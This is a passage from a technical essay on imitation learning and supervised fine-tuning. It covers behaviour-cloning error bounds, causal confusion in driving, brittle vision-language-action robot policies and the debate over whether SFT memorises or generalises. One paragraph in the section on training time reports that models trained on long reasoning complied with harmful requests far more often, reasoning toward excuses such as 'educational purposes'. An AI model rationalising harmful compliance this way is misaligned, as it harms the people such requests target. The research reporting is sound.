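Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the slip rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how well a policy performs after training on a fixed number of recordings. Longer tasks allow more mistakes, but their recordings also contain more evidence about the expert. A policy that slips at random in 1 per cent of steps departs from the expert at least once in about 63 per cent of 100-step recordings. It would match all five of a set of five recordings less than 1 per cent of the time, so a learner could reject it after only a few recordings.

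Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. The learner has 1,000 candidate policies that are also consistent in this way, and one of them is the expert's. A candidate that departs from the expert in a share *q* of all runs has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ of matching *n* recordings. After 1,000 recordings, we can be 95 per cent certain that every candidate that matches them all departs from the expert in at most 1 per cent of runs. This result doesn't depend on the number of steps in a run.

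Foster and colleagues extend this to much larger sets of policies, including neural networks, if the learner minimises the log loss, the same loss that supervised fine-tuning uses. For a finite set of candidates Π and an expert who doesn't vary, the learner falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most about

$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where *R* is the largest total reward that a run can earn. If the only reward is 1 for a packed pair of shoes, the length of the task makes no difference. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, *R* equals *T*, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length and not to its square.

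This result holds only if the set of candidates contains the expert's policy and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner trains a separate policy for each step, each policy learns from only *n* actions, and the extra factor of *T* returns. Experts who vary their actions are harder to copy, because a candidate can be correct even when a recorded action differs from its most likely one. For such experts, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case when every step can earn a reward, but Foster and colleagues show that growth becomes linear if mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

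Experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider tested the prediction by varying task length. With total reward on a fixed scale, the learner's shortfall stayed the same or fell slightly as the task grew longer. The theory also applies to text, where each token a model writes becomes part of its next input. In simplified text-generation experiments, length again made little difference, though the results were less uniform.

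### Why movements are harder to copy than words

A language model can choose exactly the same token as the expert. But if the expert turns a joint by 3.127 degrees, a robot copying it may turn its own by 3.126, and it will probably be slightly off at every step. Almost every run therefore differs from the expert somewhere, so counting the runs that differ doesn't help. The analysis has to consider whether the small differences grow instead.

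In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors in copying an expert can grow exponentially, even when disturbances to the robot die out by themselves and the expert's actions are smooth and free of randomness. For some such systems, any policy that is also smooth and free of randomness can have a larger error when it controls the robot than on the recordings, by a factor exponential in the number of steps. For example, an error of 0.01 millimetres that grew by 10 per cent per step would reach about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

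The proof uses two robots that the learner can't tell apart from the recordings. Each robot has its own expert, whose corrections keep that robot stable but would make the other unstable. Sending no commands would keep both robots stable, because disturbances die out on their own, but it would copy the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that copies the expert well makes one of the robots unstable. The argument depends on the form of the policy, not on how it is trained, so it covers every method that learns only from recordings.

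Two popular techniques avoid the assumptions of the proof. In **action chunking**, the policy chooses several movements at once and carries them out before observing the situation again. A **diffusion policy** starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement, so its randomness can depend on the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system designed to be hard to copy. Errors built up most with ordinary behaviour cloning, less with a diffusion policy, and least when the diffusion policy chose four or eight movements at a time. But over the whole run, a robot that received no commands stayed closer to the right path than any of the learned policies did.

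Better recordings can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works, with limited compounding of errors, if the recorded positions are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The shop could try to get such data by nudging the arm during recordings, so that staff have to correct it. Without such a spread, exponential growth in error can be unavoidable for robots that are unstable by themselves, whatever the learning method. These are worst-case results, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also has continuous movements, didn't perform worse as the number of steps grew.

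### Braking because the brake light is on

A learner may also copy the right actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two cars that learn from the same recordings of a human driver. Car A's camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Car B's camera shows the same view with the dashboard covered.

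Suppose two cars learn to drive from recordings of an expert, and only car A's input includes a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light predicts the driver's action well, and car A learns to brake when the light is on. Car B has to learn from the road that drivers brake for pedestrians. Both cars fit the recordings, but when car A drives itself, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until it brakes. Car A's policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause, an error called **causal confusion**.

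To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained policies with and without a record of the previous action in their input on five control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the game Pong. All of the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies without the record approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the record improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the game score.

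They found the same pattern in another group's results from a realistic driving game. Two policies with the same network design learned to drive, one with information about the car's past path and one without.

| Measure | With past path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
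| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

An engineer who chose between these policies by their held-out error would pick the one that drives worse. In the shoe example from the first section, all the rules got the same score on a held-out test, but here the policy that relies on the accidental feature scores better. The ranges for interventions and collisions are wide and overlap, so the driving results are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

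DAgger can correct the error. When car A approaches a pedestrian with its light off, the expert says to brake, which breaks the link between the light and the action. De Haan and colleagues propose a method that needs far fewer questions to the expert. They train one network while hiding random parts of its input, so that it learns a policy for every possible set of relevant features. They then either ask the expert about the situations where these policies disagree most, or let the policies act and compare their rewards. Either way, the learner needs information that the original recordings don't contain.

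### Robots that remember places

Many current robot policies are **vision-language-action models**, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, where many succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

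Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that these scores mostly reflect memorised movements. They moved objects from their positions in the training demonstrations. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell sharply once the object was more than 0.2 units from its original position, and then reached zero. The newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. With all three models, the arm tended to reach for the object's old position.

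Zhou and colleagues ran each model 50 times per task in their main experiments. On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time after objects moved, while the other two models never succeeded. A model that fails all 50 runs of a single task could still have a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent, but this uncertainty is small compared with a fall from above 90 per cent.

The learned behaviour was too general as well as too specific. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle had been. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup.

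*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the models. OpenVLA-OFT and π0-fast are variants of OpenVLA and π0.

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Background changed | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
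| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 | 70.3 |

Changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose reduced success rates the most. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 59.7 per cent with a wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without one.

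Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks hardly changed when they deleted the instruction, which explains why the model seems to cope well with reworded instructions. When they asked models for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

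LIBERO's design probably explains much of this. Zhou and colleagues point out that its test tasks repeat the instructions, scenes, objects and goals of the training tasks, with only tiny changes in position. If a scene always comes with the same request, a model can ignore the request and still score perfectly. So the failure to fetch the tomato sauce is evidence about training on that small dataset and doesn't show that these models can't learn to follow instructions. π0.5 tolerated about twice as much displacement as π0, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its larger network and more varied training data.

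Real robots also reach for old positions. In *Affordance Field Intervention*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested π0 on a real arm, with 20 trials per condition. It put a carrot in a pot 17 times under familiar conditions, but only 6 times when the carrot's position changed. The 95 per cent intervals are roughly 64 to 95 per cent and 15 to 52 per cent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across this and two other tasks, removing a lid and putting a pen in a slot, changes in position reduced successes from 53 to 25 out of 60.

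Xu and colleagues then added a program that locates the object and guides the arm towards it when the arm gets stuck. Success with the moved carrot rose from 6 to 13 out of 20 without retraining. The sample is small, but the result suggests that π0 had learned how to grasp the carrot and often failed only because it moved the arm to the wrong place.

### Blind spots that averages hide

An, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, placed a single distracting object, unrelated to the task, in each cell of a 14 × 14 grid in turn, while keeping the target, instruction, camera and robot the same. Each full test took roughly 9,800 runs. They tested five models on LIBERO and four of them on a second simulated benchmark, VLA-Arena.

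With the distracting object present, the models failed in 15 to 58 per cent of runs, from UniVLA on LIBERO at the low end to OpenVLA-OFT on VLA-Arena at the high end. Failures clustered in particular areas, which differed from model to model. This helps explain why Fei and colleagues found that extra objects barely affected several models, including π0. A model can handle clutter in most places and still fail often when the clutter is in one corner, so the result depends on where the tester puts it.

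These blind spots also appear with training data other than LIBERO's. Versions of π0.5 adapted to three different benchmarks failed in 31, 36 and 33 per cent of runs.

An and colleagues then had people record new demonstrations with the distracting object in the areas where a model failed, and fine-tuned the model on them. Failure rates fell by 40 to 85 per cent. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the rate fell from 31 to 16 per cent after one round and to 8 per cent after a second, then rose slightly to 10 per cent after a third. An and colleagues don't compare this with adding the same number of demonstrations from random positions, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

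### More demonstrations or more varied ones

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, make that comparison more directly. They fine-tuned π0.5 to put a named object in a named container, then tested each version of the model once on the same 50 layouts with a real robot. Every layout contained six objects and three containers from a pool of 100 items. They compared doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations with three changes to the data:

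- They edited distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the path to the target, so that the recorded movement was still correct.
- They added detailed descriptions of each movement, including which object the gripper held and where.
- They cut recordings of random movements and failed attempts into pieces and labelled each piece with what the robot did in it. Part of a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, for example, might become a correct example of "move the empty gripper left and open it".

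They also ran 50 separate trials with a distracting object near the wrist camera and 50 in which the gripper closed on nothing. The table gives each percentage with the half-width of its 95 per cent interval.

| Training data | Success | Distractor failures | Lifts with an empty gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42 ± 14 | 68 ± 13 | 82 ± 11 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48 ± 14 | 66 ± 13 | 80 ± 11 |
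| 500, with edited images and descriptions | 64 ± 13 | 30 ± 13 | 76 ± 12 |
| 500, with all three changes | 84 ± 10 | 20 ± 11 | 24 ± 12 |

The improvement from 42 to 48 per cent is well within the uncertainty. The improvement to 84 per cent exceeds it, though part of that gain comes from failed attempts, which ordinary demonstrations leave out. Edited images and descriptions alone gave 64 per cent, with an uncertainty interval that overlaps the one for doubled demonstrations.

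Liu and colleagues explain why adding more of the same data helps so little. Suppose every demonstration that mentions a bowl shows the robot picking it up. Once the learner has seen the word "bowl", the verb adds zero bits of information, and a thousand more demonstrations of picking up bowls would not change that. If half of the bowl demonstrations showed the robot pushing the bowl, the verb would add one bit, and a learner that ignored it would be wrong half the time.

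Lifting after an empty grasp is a different problem, because in successful demonstrations the robot always lifts after closing its gripper. Descriptions and edited images can't teach it to do anything else. These failures stayed at 76 per cent until the training data included recordings in which the robot made a different movement after closing its gripper.

The variation also has to preserve the correct action. Liu and colleagues tried placing distracting objects at random, sometimes in the gripper's path, so some of the recorded movements would have hit them. Success was 40 per cent, slightly below the 42 per cent for unedited data. Rewording the instructions raised success to only 44 per cent, and adding successful demonstrations of the same total length as the added recordings raised it to only 46 per cent. Removing the wrist camera cut distractor failures to 12 per cent, but it also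 cut success to 26 per cent, because the robot needs that camera to find the right object.

A repeat of the comparison used 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations, with three copies of the model trained each time. Ordinary fine-tuning gave success rates of 30, 36, 42 and 48 per cent. With the three changes, the rates were 48, 66, 84 and 96 per cent, so 125 demonstrations with the changes did as well as 1,000 without. The training and test layouts draw on the same 100 items, so these results are better evidence of generalisation to new arrangements than to new kinds of object.

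Liu and colleagues also tested models on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. When trained only on demonstrations from clean scenes, the original π0.5 succeeded in 46.0 per cent of scenes with random textures, lighting and clutter. When trained on demonstrations from both clean and randomised scenes, it succeeded in 76.8 per cent, and it also did better in clean scenes (82.7 against 70.7 per cent). With clean demonstrations only, their three changes raised success in randomised scenes to 58.2 per cent, so editing the data made up for part of the missing variety but helped less than demonstrations from varied scenes.

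### Separating the skill from the object

Another approach is to change the learner so that it prefers a different rule. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded a real robot rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana 5 centimetres back. These demonstrations fit both "do what the verb says" and "do whatever goes with this object". The researchers then swapped the actions in the instructions, for example by asking for the banana to be rotated. The models π0.5 and OTTER performed almost perfectly on the original pairs but failed to transfer the skills to the swapped ones.

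Tsagkas and colleagues built a model that receives the skill and the object as separate text inputs. It uses a pretrained vision model to find the object, and a separate part of the network chooses the movement for the skill. They keep the vision model fixed during training, so a handful of demonstrations can't change what it has already learned about objects such as carrots and bananas. They also hide the detailed image features half the time, which makes it harder for the network to tie a movement to an object's appearance.

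After training on the same kind of demonstrations, this model reliably applied each skill to the other object. Tsagkas and colleagues report that it also applied the skills to objects that never appeared in the demonstrations. The demonstrations didn't show that skills and objects are separate; the designers supplied that assumption. It would be wrong for tasks where the right movement depends on the object. A robot that has learned to lift a mug by its handle, for example, needs a different grip for a banana.

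## Fine-tuning language models on demonstrations

The robots in the previous section learned movements that depended on places and objects that were the same in every demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can similarly make a language model depend on a particular wording or format. The arithmetic of a single training step partly explains why.

### One training step

A language model computes a score, called a **logit**, for every token it could write next. If the logits are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, token *i* gets the probability

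$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

When token *k* is the demonstrated one, the loss is −log *p*ₖ, which equals −*z*ₖ plus the logarithm of the sum. Differentiating this gives the change in each logit for a step of size *η*:

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(t_i - p_i),$$

where the target *t*ᵢ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. The demonstrated token's logit rises in proportion to the probability it still lacks, and every other logit falls in proportion to the probability it has.

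Suppose the shop's model can open a reply in three equally acceptable ways, each a single token. A member of staff happened to use the third. The table shows the effect of steps of size 1.

| Opening | Probability before | First change in logit | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are sorry" | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| "Thank you for telling us" | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
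| "Your refund is on its way" | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The other two openings were just as good, but training made them less likely because nobody demonstrated them. The formula doesn't measure quality, and it lowers likely alternatives the most while hardly changing unlikely ones. Suppose the model also gives a rude opening a probability of 1 per cent, and the third opening 19 per cent instead of 20. The first step then raises the rude opening to 1.03 per cent, because the two good alternatives lose so much more. The second step lowers it to 0.85 per cent.

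Real training changes the logits only through the model's parameters, which also affect its replies to other messages. Suppose a tiny model's logit for apologising is the sum of three parameters. One applies to every message, one to messages that mention a refund, and one to messages from unhappy customers. At first the model apologises 20 per cent of the time, whatever the message. Training on one apology to an unhappy customer who wants a refund, with a step of size 1, raises all three parameters by 0.8. The probability of an apology rises to 73 per cent for similar messages. It also rises to 55 per cent for an unhappy customer with a late parcel, whose message shares two of the three parameters, and to 36 per cent for someone who wants a pancake recipe, whose message shares only one. The demonstration contained no information about parcels or pancakes. Without the parameter for unhappy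 customers, the model would apologise equally often to both of these people.

### Lost variety and fixed formats

A model can minimise the loss while giving probability to several answers. If staff reply to the same message with one opening seven times and another three times, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But many datasets pair each prompt with a single response, so the loss keeps falling until that response has a probability of 1. Every further pass over the data takes more probability away from the alternatives, as the last column of the table shows.

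Demonstrations repeat their format more than their content. In the ten shoe replies, the item and the amount change with each customer, so the model has to take them from the customer's message. The apology is the same in every reply, so 15 passes over the ten replies give training 150 occasions to raise its probability.

Developers often want this effect. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried to train a Llama model by reinforcement learning (RL) without SFT first. The model wrote long, rambling answers that a program couldn't score, and every run failed to improve. SFT gave the model a stable format, after which RL worked. However, the model may keep to that format when a prompt asks for a different one.

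### The claim that SFT memorises

The title of Chu and colleagues' paper, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", became a slogan. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game called GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards and must combine their numbers, using each once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new values. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through city streets. It answered in compass directions such as "northeast" in training and had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

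After a short round of SFT as a common starting point, training continued with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the results under the new rules. Card scores are the percentage of games solved, and navigation scores are the percentage of single steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
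| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Changing the visual input had similar effects. Training on black cards with RL raised success on red cards from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent, while SFT on the same cards lowered it from 23.6 to 13.7 per cent. Training on routes in New York with RL raised success in other cities from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent, while SFT on the same routes lowered it from 16.7 to 11.1 per cent.

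The shared starting point and equal computation make this a careful comparison, but the two methods didn't use the same information. During RL, a checking program gave the model feedback and let it revise its answer. When the researchers allowed only one check in the text card game, RL improved success under the new rules by 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 points with ten checks. RL also failed to repair a model after too much SFT.

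The 1.3 per cent in text navigation is lower than random guessing among a handful of moves would give. A model that had only failed to learn the streets should do better, so this one may have kept answering in compass directions.

### Fixed prompts as a shortcut

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that always called the four moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt gave the moves new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4, both models' success fell to zero.

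They then built a "fake environment" in which the prompt required numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93 per cent of these puzzles. It could still play Sokoban, but it answered in the old words whatever the prompt required. The list of moves had never changed in training, so it didn't help the model predict the right answer, just as the verb didn't help the robots when every bowl demonstration was a pick-up.

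Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the data. They replaced the names of the moves with four random words in each training example, explained in the prompt. They also trained on worked reasoning, known as **chain of thought**, in which the response sets out intermediate steps before the answer. These are Qwen's success rates in Sokoban, in per cent:

| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake environment |
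|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 0 |
| Worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 3 |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 0 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 90 | 69 | 10 | 0 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles, which improved only with worked reasoning.

Varied prompts helped less in the card game. They raised Llama's success from 0 to 64 per cent when the face cards counted as 5, but only from 0 to 6 per cent in the test that Chu and colleagues had used, where the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. Worked reasoning alone raised it to 86 per cent, and worked reasoning with varied prompts raised it to 89. Qwen's failures in the card game also don't fit the fixed-prompt explanation well, since it scored only 1 per cent in the fake version. A fixed prompt therefore explains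 the Sokoban failures better than it explains the card-game result that started the dispute.

The comparison with RL is weaker evidence. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with RL on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues kept only its correct answers, so the SFT models were imitating the output of an RL-trained model. When they trained Llama with RL themselves, it solved only 43 per cent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, less than half the share it solved after answers-only SFT. For each method, they also reported the checkpoint with the highest average score on the same tests.

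### Training time, data and model size

The demonstrations in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* contained no long worked reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied SFT on such reasoning alone, varying one factor at a time. Its main dataset had 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B, whose final answers were all verified. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on this dataset and tested the model on mathematics, programming, science and instruction following.

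One pass over the data gave the familiar result that mathematics improved a lot while other skills improved little or got worse. But over eight passes, several of the other scores dipped and then climbed above their starting level, so someone who stopped at the dip would conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. The model's responses lengthened sharply at first and later got shorter. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model first copies the length of the demonstrations and only later learns to use the methods in them.

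To separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of updates, one experiment compared training on 2,500 examples seen eight times with training on 20,000 seen once, keeping the number and size of updates the same. The repeated examples led to higher scores, with 59.9 against 46.8 per cent on graduate-level science questions and 51.7 against 45.4 per cent on programming. Repetition can therefore help a model as well as narrow it, and a model may need several passes to learn responses thousands of tokens long at all. But scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, after 16 passes at a high learning rate that never decreased.

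The data comparison changed only the demonstrations and kept the model and training schedule the same. The first three datasets below use the same questions. Countdown is an arithmetic game like GeneralPoints. Scores are percentages.

| Training data | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
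| Mathematics, same solutions without the reasoning | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, short human solutions of mixed quality | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The Countdown demonstrations contain no science or programming, but they show the solver trying a route, checking it and going back. That habit seems to have carried over to other subjects. It didn't help with following instructions, and it carried over less well in weaker models. When Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models of different sizes on the main dataset, the largest improved broadly, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test.

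The same persistence can generalise too far. After training on long reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests much more often. In 67 per cent of responses to such requests, the model reasoned towards an excuse, such as that the answer was for educational purposes. The rate was 31 per cent after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6 per cent before training.

Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same base model with the same questions, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on other skills were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the total computation differed. SFT also had the advantage of demonstrations from a larger model, while RL used the smaller model's own attempts.

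### Matching what RL sees

During RL, a model usually attempts each question several times, while an SFT dataset may contain only one solution per question. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked how much of RL's advantage comes from this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning. The base model scored 33.8 and RL raised this to 43.8.

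With one correct solution per question, the SFT score depended on which model wrote the solutions. Training on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B scored 34.9, and training on solutions from the RL-trained version of the model itself scored 38.7. A mixture with 30 per cent from Qwen3-14B scored 40.1. Data from a model close to the learner worked better than data from a stronger one, though adding some variety helped.

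Part of the gap seems to come from answer formatting. MMLU-Pro, one of the 12 tests, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score at least 10 per cent. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, the model scored 1.1 per cent, and 0.8 per cent on a related test. It may have kept using its training data's answer format, which the scoring program couldn't read, much as the models in the boxed-answer experiment kept boxing their answers. These two tests account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points by which this version trailed RL.

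Hou and colleagues then matched the amount of data in stages. RL had made eight attempts per question. When SFT used as many correct solutions to each question as RL had found, 39,623 in all, it scored slightly below RL. Adding 98,641 wrong attempts to match RL's total brought SFT level with RL, at 43.7 against 43.8. When 10 per cent of this full set came from Qwen3-14B, SFT scored 44.4. That lead over RL is about one standard error, and the error estimate leaves out differences between training runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and RL were again almost equal, at 42.6 and 42.5.

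SFT trains the model to imitate the wrong attempts too, which may help because many contain sound steps before the mistake. But including them means the fully matched dataset is no longer positive-only. The 39,623 correct solutions are the fairer test of what good examples can do alone, and training on them left a small gap.

A further comparison used roughly as much computation as RL but repeated fewer distinct attempts, and reasoning outside mathematics got worse. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' findings on repetition, but they also got their best results from the larger dataset when both datasets went through eight passes. A model may need several passes to learn long solutions and still benefit from seeing new ones.

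More attempts also show more ways of solving a problem. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138, most of them rare. They trained one model on solutions that used only the common methods and another on the full range. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used rare methods 40 times in its correct answers, while the second used them 108 times.

This is consistent with how the training step works, since an acceptable answer loses probability whenever the demonstration shows a different one. RL needn't have that effect. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts, and training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the group's average. If all three openings in the shop example earn full marks, every attempt is exactly average and the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Hou and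 colleagues prove something similar for a simplified one-layer network, in which RL learns all the correct answers equally, while SFT fails on new problems that require methods too rare in its data. The proof assumes that RL has the exact average reward, which a real training run has to estimate from a few attempts.

GRPO also makes no update when all attempts at a question are right or all are wrong, so it learns only from questions of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to this selection and proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, removing the questions that RL never solved improved SFT's results outside mathematics, even though it shrank the dataset.

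### Changing the loss

Another group of methods keeps the demonstrations and changes how the model learns from them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by rewriting the SFT gradient as if the model were learning from its own attempts. For a demonstrated reply *y*\* to a message *x*, and a model that writes reply *y* with probability *p*(*y*|*x*),

$$\nabla \mathrm{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{p(y\mid x)}\,\nabla \log p(y\mid x)\right].$$

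The average runs over replies the model might write. The numerator is 1 if the reply exactly matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise, like a reward for perfect copying. The denominator makes that reward larger the less likely the reply was. Wu and colleagues argue that this weighting makes training overfit to rare, surprising replies. Their remedy, **dynamic fine-tuning**, multiplies the loss for each token by the token's current probability:

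$$\mathrm{loss} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t.$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of the demonstrated token at position *t*, and sg means that training treats the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient.

In the shop example, the third opening had a probability of 0.2, so the step shrinks to a fifth of its size. The probabilities move to 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24, compared with 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46 under ordinary SFT. The good alternatives keep more of their probability, but the model also learns less from the demonstration.

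Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics solutions and tested each on five sets of mathematics problems. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9 to 18.0 per cent with ordinary SFT and to 31.6 with dynamic fine-tuning. On one set of olympiad problems, SFT lowered that model's score from 15.9 to 12.6, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 27.1. Weaker models gained less. LLaMA-3.2-3B reached an average of 3.2 per cent with SFT and 4.7 with dynamic fine-tuning. The tests did not measure the effect of either method on unrelated skills.

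Their explanation is less convincing than their results. The weight 1/*p* is large when *p* is tiny, but the model would write such a reply with probability *p*, so the two cancel in the average. In the logit formula, one demonstrated token never moves a logit by more than the step size. The source of the solutions may matter more. They came from NuminaMath, as did the mixed-quality human solutions that lowered scores in the experiments by Ren and colleagues. If many of the surprising tokens were mistakes, a method that gives them less weight would help.

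However, a token the model gives a low probability can also be what the demonstration is meant to teach. Suppose the shop introduces a new returns address, and the model gives its first word a probability of one in a thousand. Dynamic fine-tuning would shrink the first training update towards that word to a thousandth of its usual size. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, criticise methods that rely on probability or loss alone, because these can't distinguish a hard reasoning step from noise. One method in their survey therefore also measures how spread out the model's predictions are. It gives extra weight to a demonstrated token when the model gives that token a low probability and another token a high one.

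**Proximal SFT** limits how far a token's probability can move from its value at a recent checkpoint. It uses a technique from PPO, an RL algorithm. Once the ratio of the current probability to the checkpoint probability passes a limit, the token stops contributing to the gradient. With a limit of 20 per cent, small steps would raise the probability of the third opening from 0.20 to about 0.24 and then stop until the checkpoint was renewed. Lin and colleagues describe the aim as avoiding overconfident updates and preserving variety. They tested two related methods that penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Both improved on answers-only SFT when the instructions changed, but less than varied prompts did, and they sometimes lowered scores on ordinary problems.

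Yu and colleagues describe most other changes to the loss as ways of weighting each example and each token. The methods they survey often use opposite weightings. Some train only on the tokens with the highest loss, while others train only on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. One method gives more weight to easy examples to protect existing skills, and another gives more weight to hard examples so that the model learns something new. Which weighting is better probably depends on whether the demonstrations contain more errors or more new information.

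### How much of the claim survives

Chu and colleagues use "memorization" to mean producing near-exact copies of training examples, but SFT did something different in these experiments. The Qwen model that kept using the old names for its moves also solved 64 per cent of puzzles on a grid larger than any in its training data. It had learned a rule for playing Sokoban and an overly specific rule for reporting moves.

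The claim holds up for SFT on short answers under a fixed prompt. Two research groups, using different models and tasks, found that such training can destroy a model's ability to follow changed instructions, and that RL from an early checkpoint does much less harm. But the claim is wrong about SFT in general, because SFT improved performance well outside its training data when that data had varied prompts, worked reasoning or more solutions per question.

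Those successes relied on data that ordinary demonstrators may not provide. Models already trained with RL wrote the reasoning that Lin and colleagues used and most of the solutions in Hou and colleagues' best mixture, and Ren and colleagues used a larger model as the teacher. SFT can evidently pass on what such models have learned. It is less clear whether it would do as well with demonstrations from people, and the short human solutions in these experiments gave poor results. The shop's ten replies share one format, answer one kind of request and contain no reasoning, so they are much closer to the conditions in which SFT failed.

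## Demonstrations of approved conduct

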